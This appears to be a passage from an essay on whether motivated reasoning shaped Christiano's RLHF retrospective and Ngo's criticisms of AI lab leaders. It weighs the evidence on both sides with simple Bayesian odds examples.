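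Evidence of motivated reasoning in a group isn't enough to show that a particular member is guilty of it. When a reader asked Ngo about particular researchers who had left OpenAI, he said he didn't want to speculate too much about individuals, because he had little relevant data and the general pattern was strong enough without it. That is a sensible limit, but he went beyond it when he wrote about Christiano.

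### Whether Christiano's retrospective is defensive

Ngo gave Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective on RLHF, but said its arguments "still seem very defensive". In the comments he went further, saying that the post was far below Christiano's usual standards and that he had to think of Christiano as "basically just defending his past self". Marks thought the same arguments mostly looked solid in retrospect. The commenter who had asked how Ngo could prove rationalization agreed that very bad or inconsistent arguments would be evidence of it, but wasn't persuaded this post was an example.

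Christiano's argument has gaps, most obviously its neglect of ChatGPT. Ngo says the original version didn't mention ChatGPT, and an archived copy would show whether he is right.

There is little evidence of a pattern of motivated reasoning, since nobody has confirmed Habryka's memory that the defence changed after ChatGPT came out. Christiano also made concessions that people seldom make when they are only defending themselves, such as offering what he thought was the best argument against the value of his work.

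There are innocent explanations too. At the start of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says he will justify the work, which he still stands behind, so readers should expect a defence. He adds that he has held his background views about alignment since 2015 and expects disagreements about RLHF to come down to them, so he and his critics may be in much the same position as Asha and Ben. He also warns readers not to treat progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, which would be odd to stress if he mainly wanted credit for RLHF.

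Suppose a reader starts with a 50 per cent probability that Christiano's wish to have done well shaped the post. If the reader thinks this influence would have made him twice as likely to neglect ChatGPT, the probability rises to 67 per cent. It falls back to 50 per cent if the reader also thinks the influence would have made him half as likely to make those concessions. Other readers will choose other numbers, but it is hard to become very confident that the wish shaped the post while giving any weight to the concessions.

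It is fair to call Christiano's post defensive if that means only that he was defending his work. The evidence that he was protecting himself is much weaker. Ngo and Marks also have reasons to care about the answer. Ngo's history of the field is more convincing if Christiano was making excuses, and Marks's own choices look better if Christiano wasn't.

### When the evidence goes and the charge stays

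Ngo withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the paper on scaling laws, but not his wider criticism of Amodei. An unfriendly reader could say that Ngo had reached his verdict first and that losing the evidence made no difference.

Ngo was mostly reasonable to keep the wider charge. The claim that Amodei sped up AI depends mainly on GPT-2 and GPT-3. A belief that rests on several pieces of evidence should get weaker when one of them fails, but it needn't be abandoned. Suppose somebody is 90 per cent confident of a charge (odds of 9 to 1), and one piece of evidence had doubled those odds. Without it, the odds are 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. Staying at 90 per cent would be suspicious, but Ngo hasn't given a figure before or after.

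The retraction didn't go far enough. Ngo had used the claim to contrast Amodei with MIRI and Janus, writing that it is "precisely the outsiders with fewest resources" who are willing to make sacrifices. OpenAI's six-month delay in publishing the scaling paper and Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, which Ngo praises in the same post, both count against that generalisation. Earlier in the post, he treats Amodei's release of the paper as evidence that Amodei wasn't following "a coherent and sensible plan". If Amodei opposed publication, the release doesn't support that conclusion, but Ngo has added no note there.

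Something similar happened with Barnes's suggestion that the small InstructGPT model had probably overfitted. When a reader asked Ngo why this didn't change his point much, he said that the large model was a hundred times bigger, so even a much smaller advantage would show that RLHF was important. He then admitted that overfitting could plausibly reduce the advantage "a long way", and said his main claim in the passage wasn't that he was confident about what would have happened. It was honest of him to think this through in public, but he also changed his main claim after the evidence for it had weakened, which is the kind of thing he criticises in other people.

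Ngo doesn't always resist evidence that favours the people he criticises. He gave Yudkowsky's praise of the RLHF research more weight than it deserved.

His lapses could also have innocent explanations. The published post is more than twice as long as an early draft, and a writer who corrects one sentence can easily forget to correct another that depends on it. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he may have reasons for his view of Amodei that he can't easily cite.

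The evidence that motive shaped Ngo's argument is about as mixed as it is for Christiano. Anyone who finds Christiano's neglect of ChatGPT damning but Ngo's lapses trivial, or the reverse, should be able to say how the cases differ. One difference is that Ngo's mistakes are easier to fix. He could deal with most of them by adding a note to the earlier passage and revising the footnote about InstructGPT.
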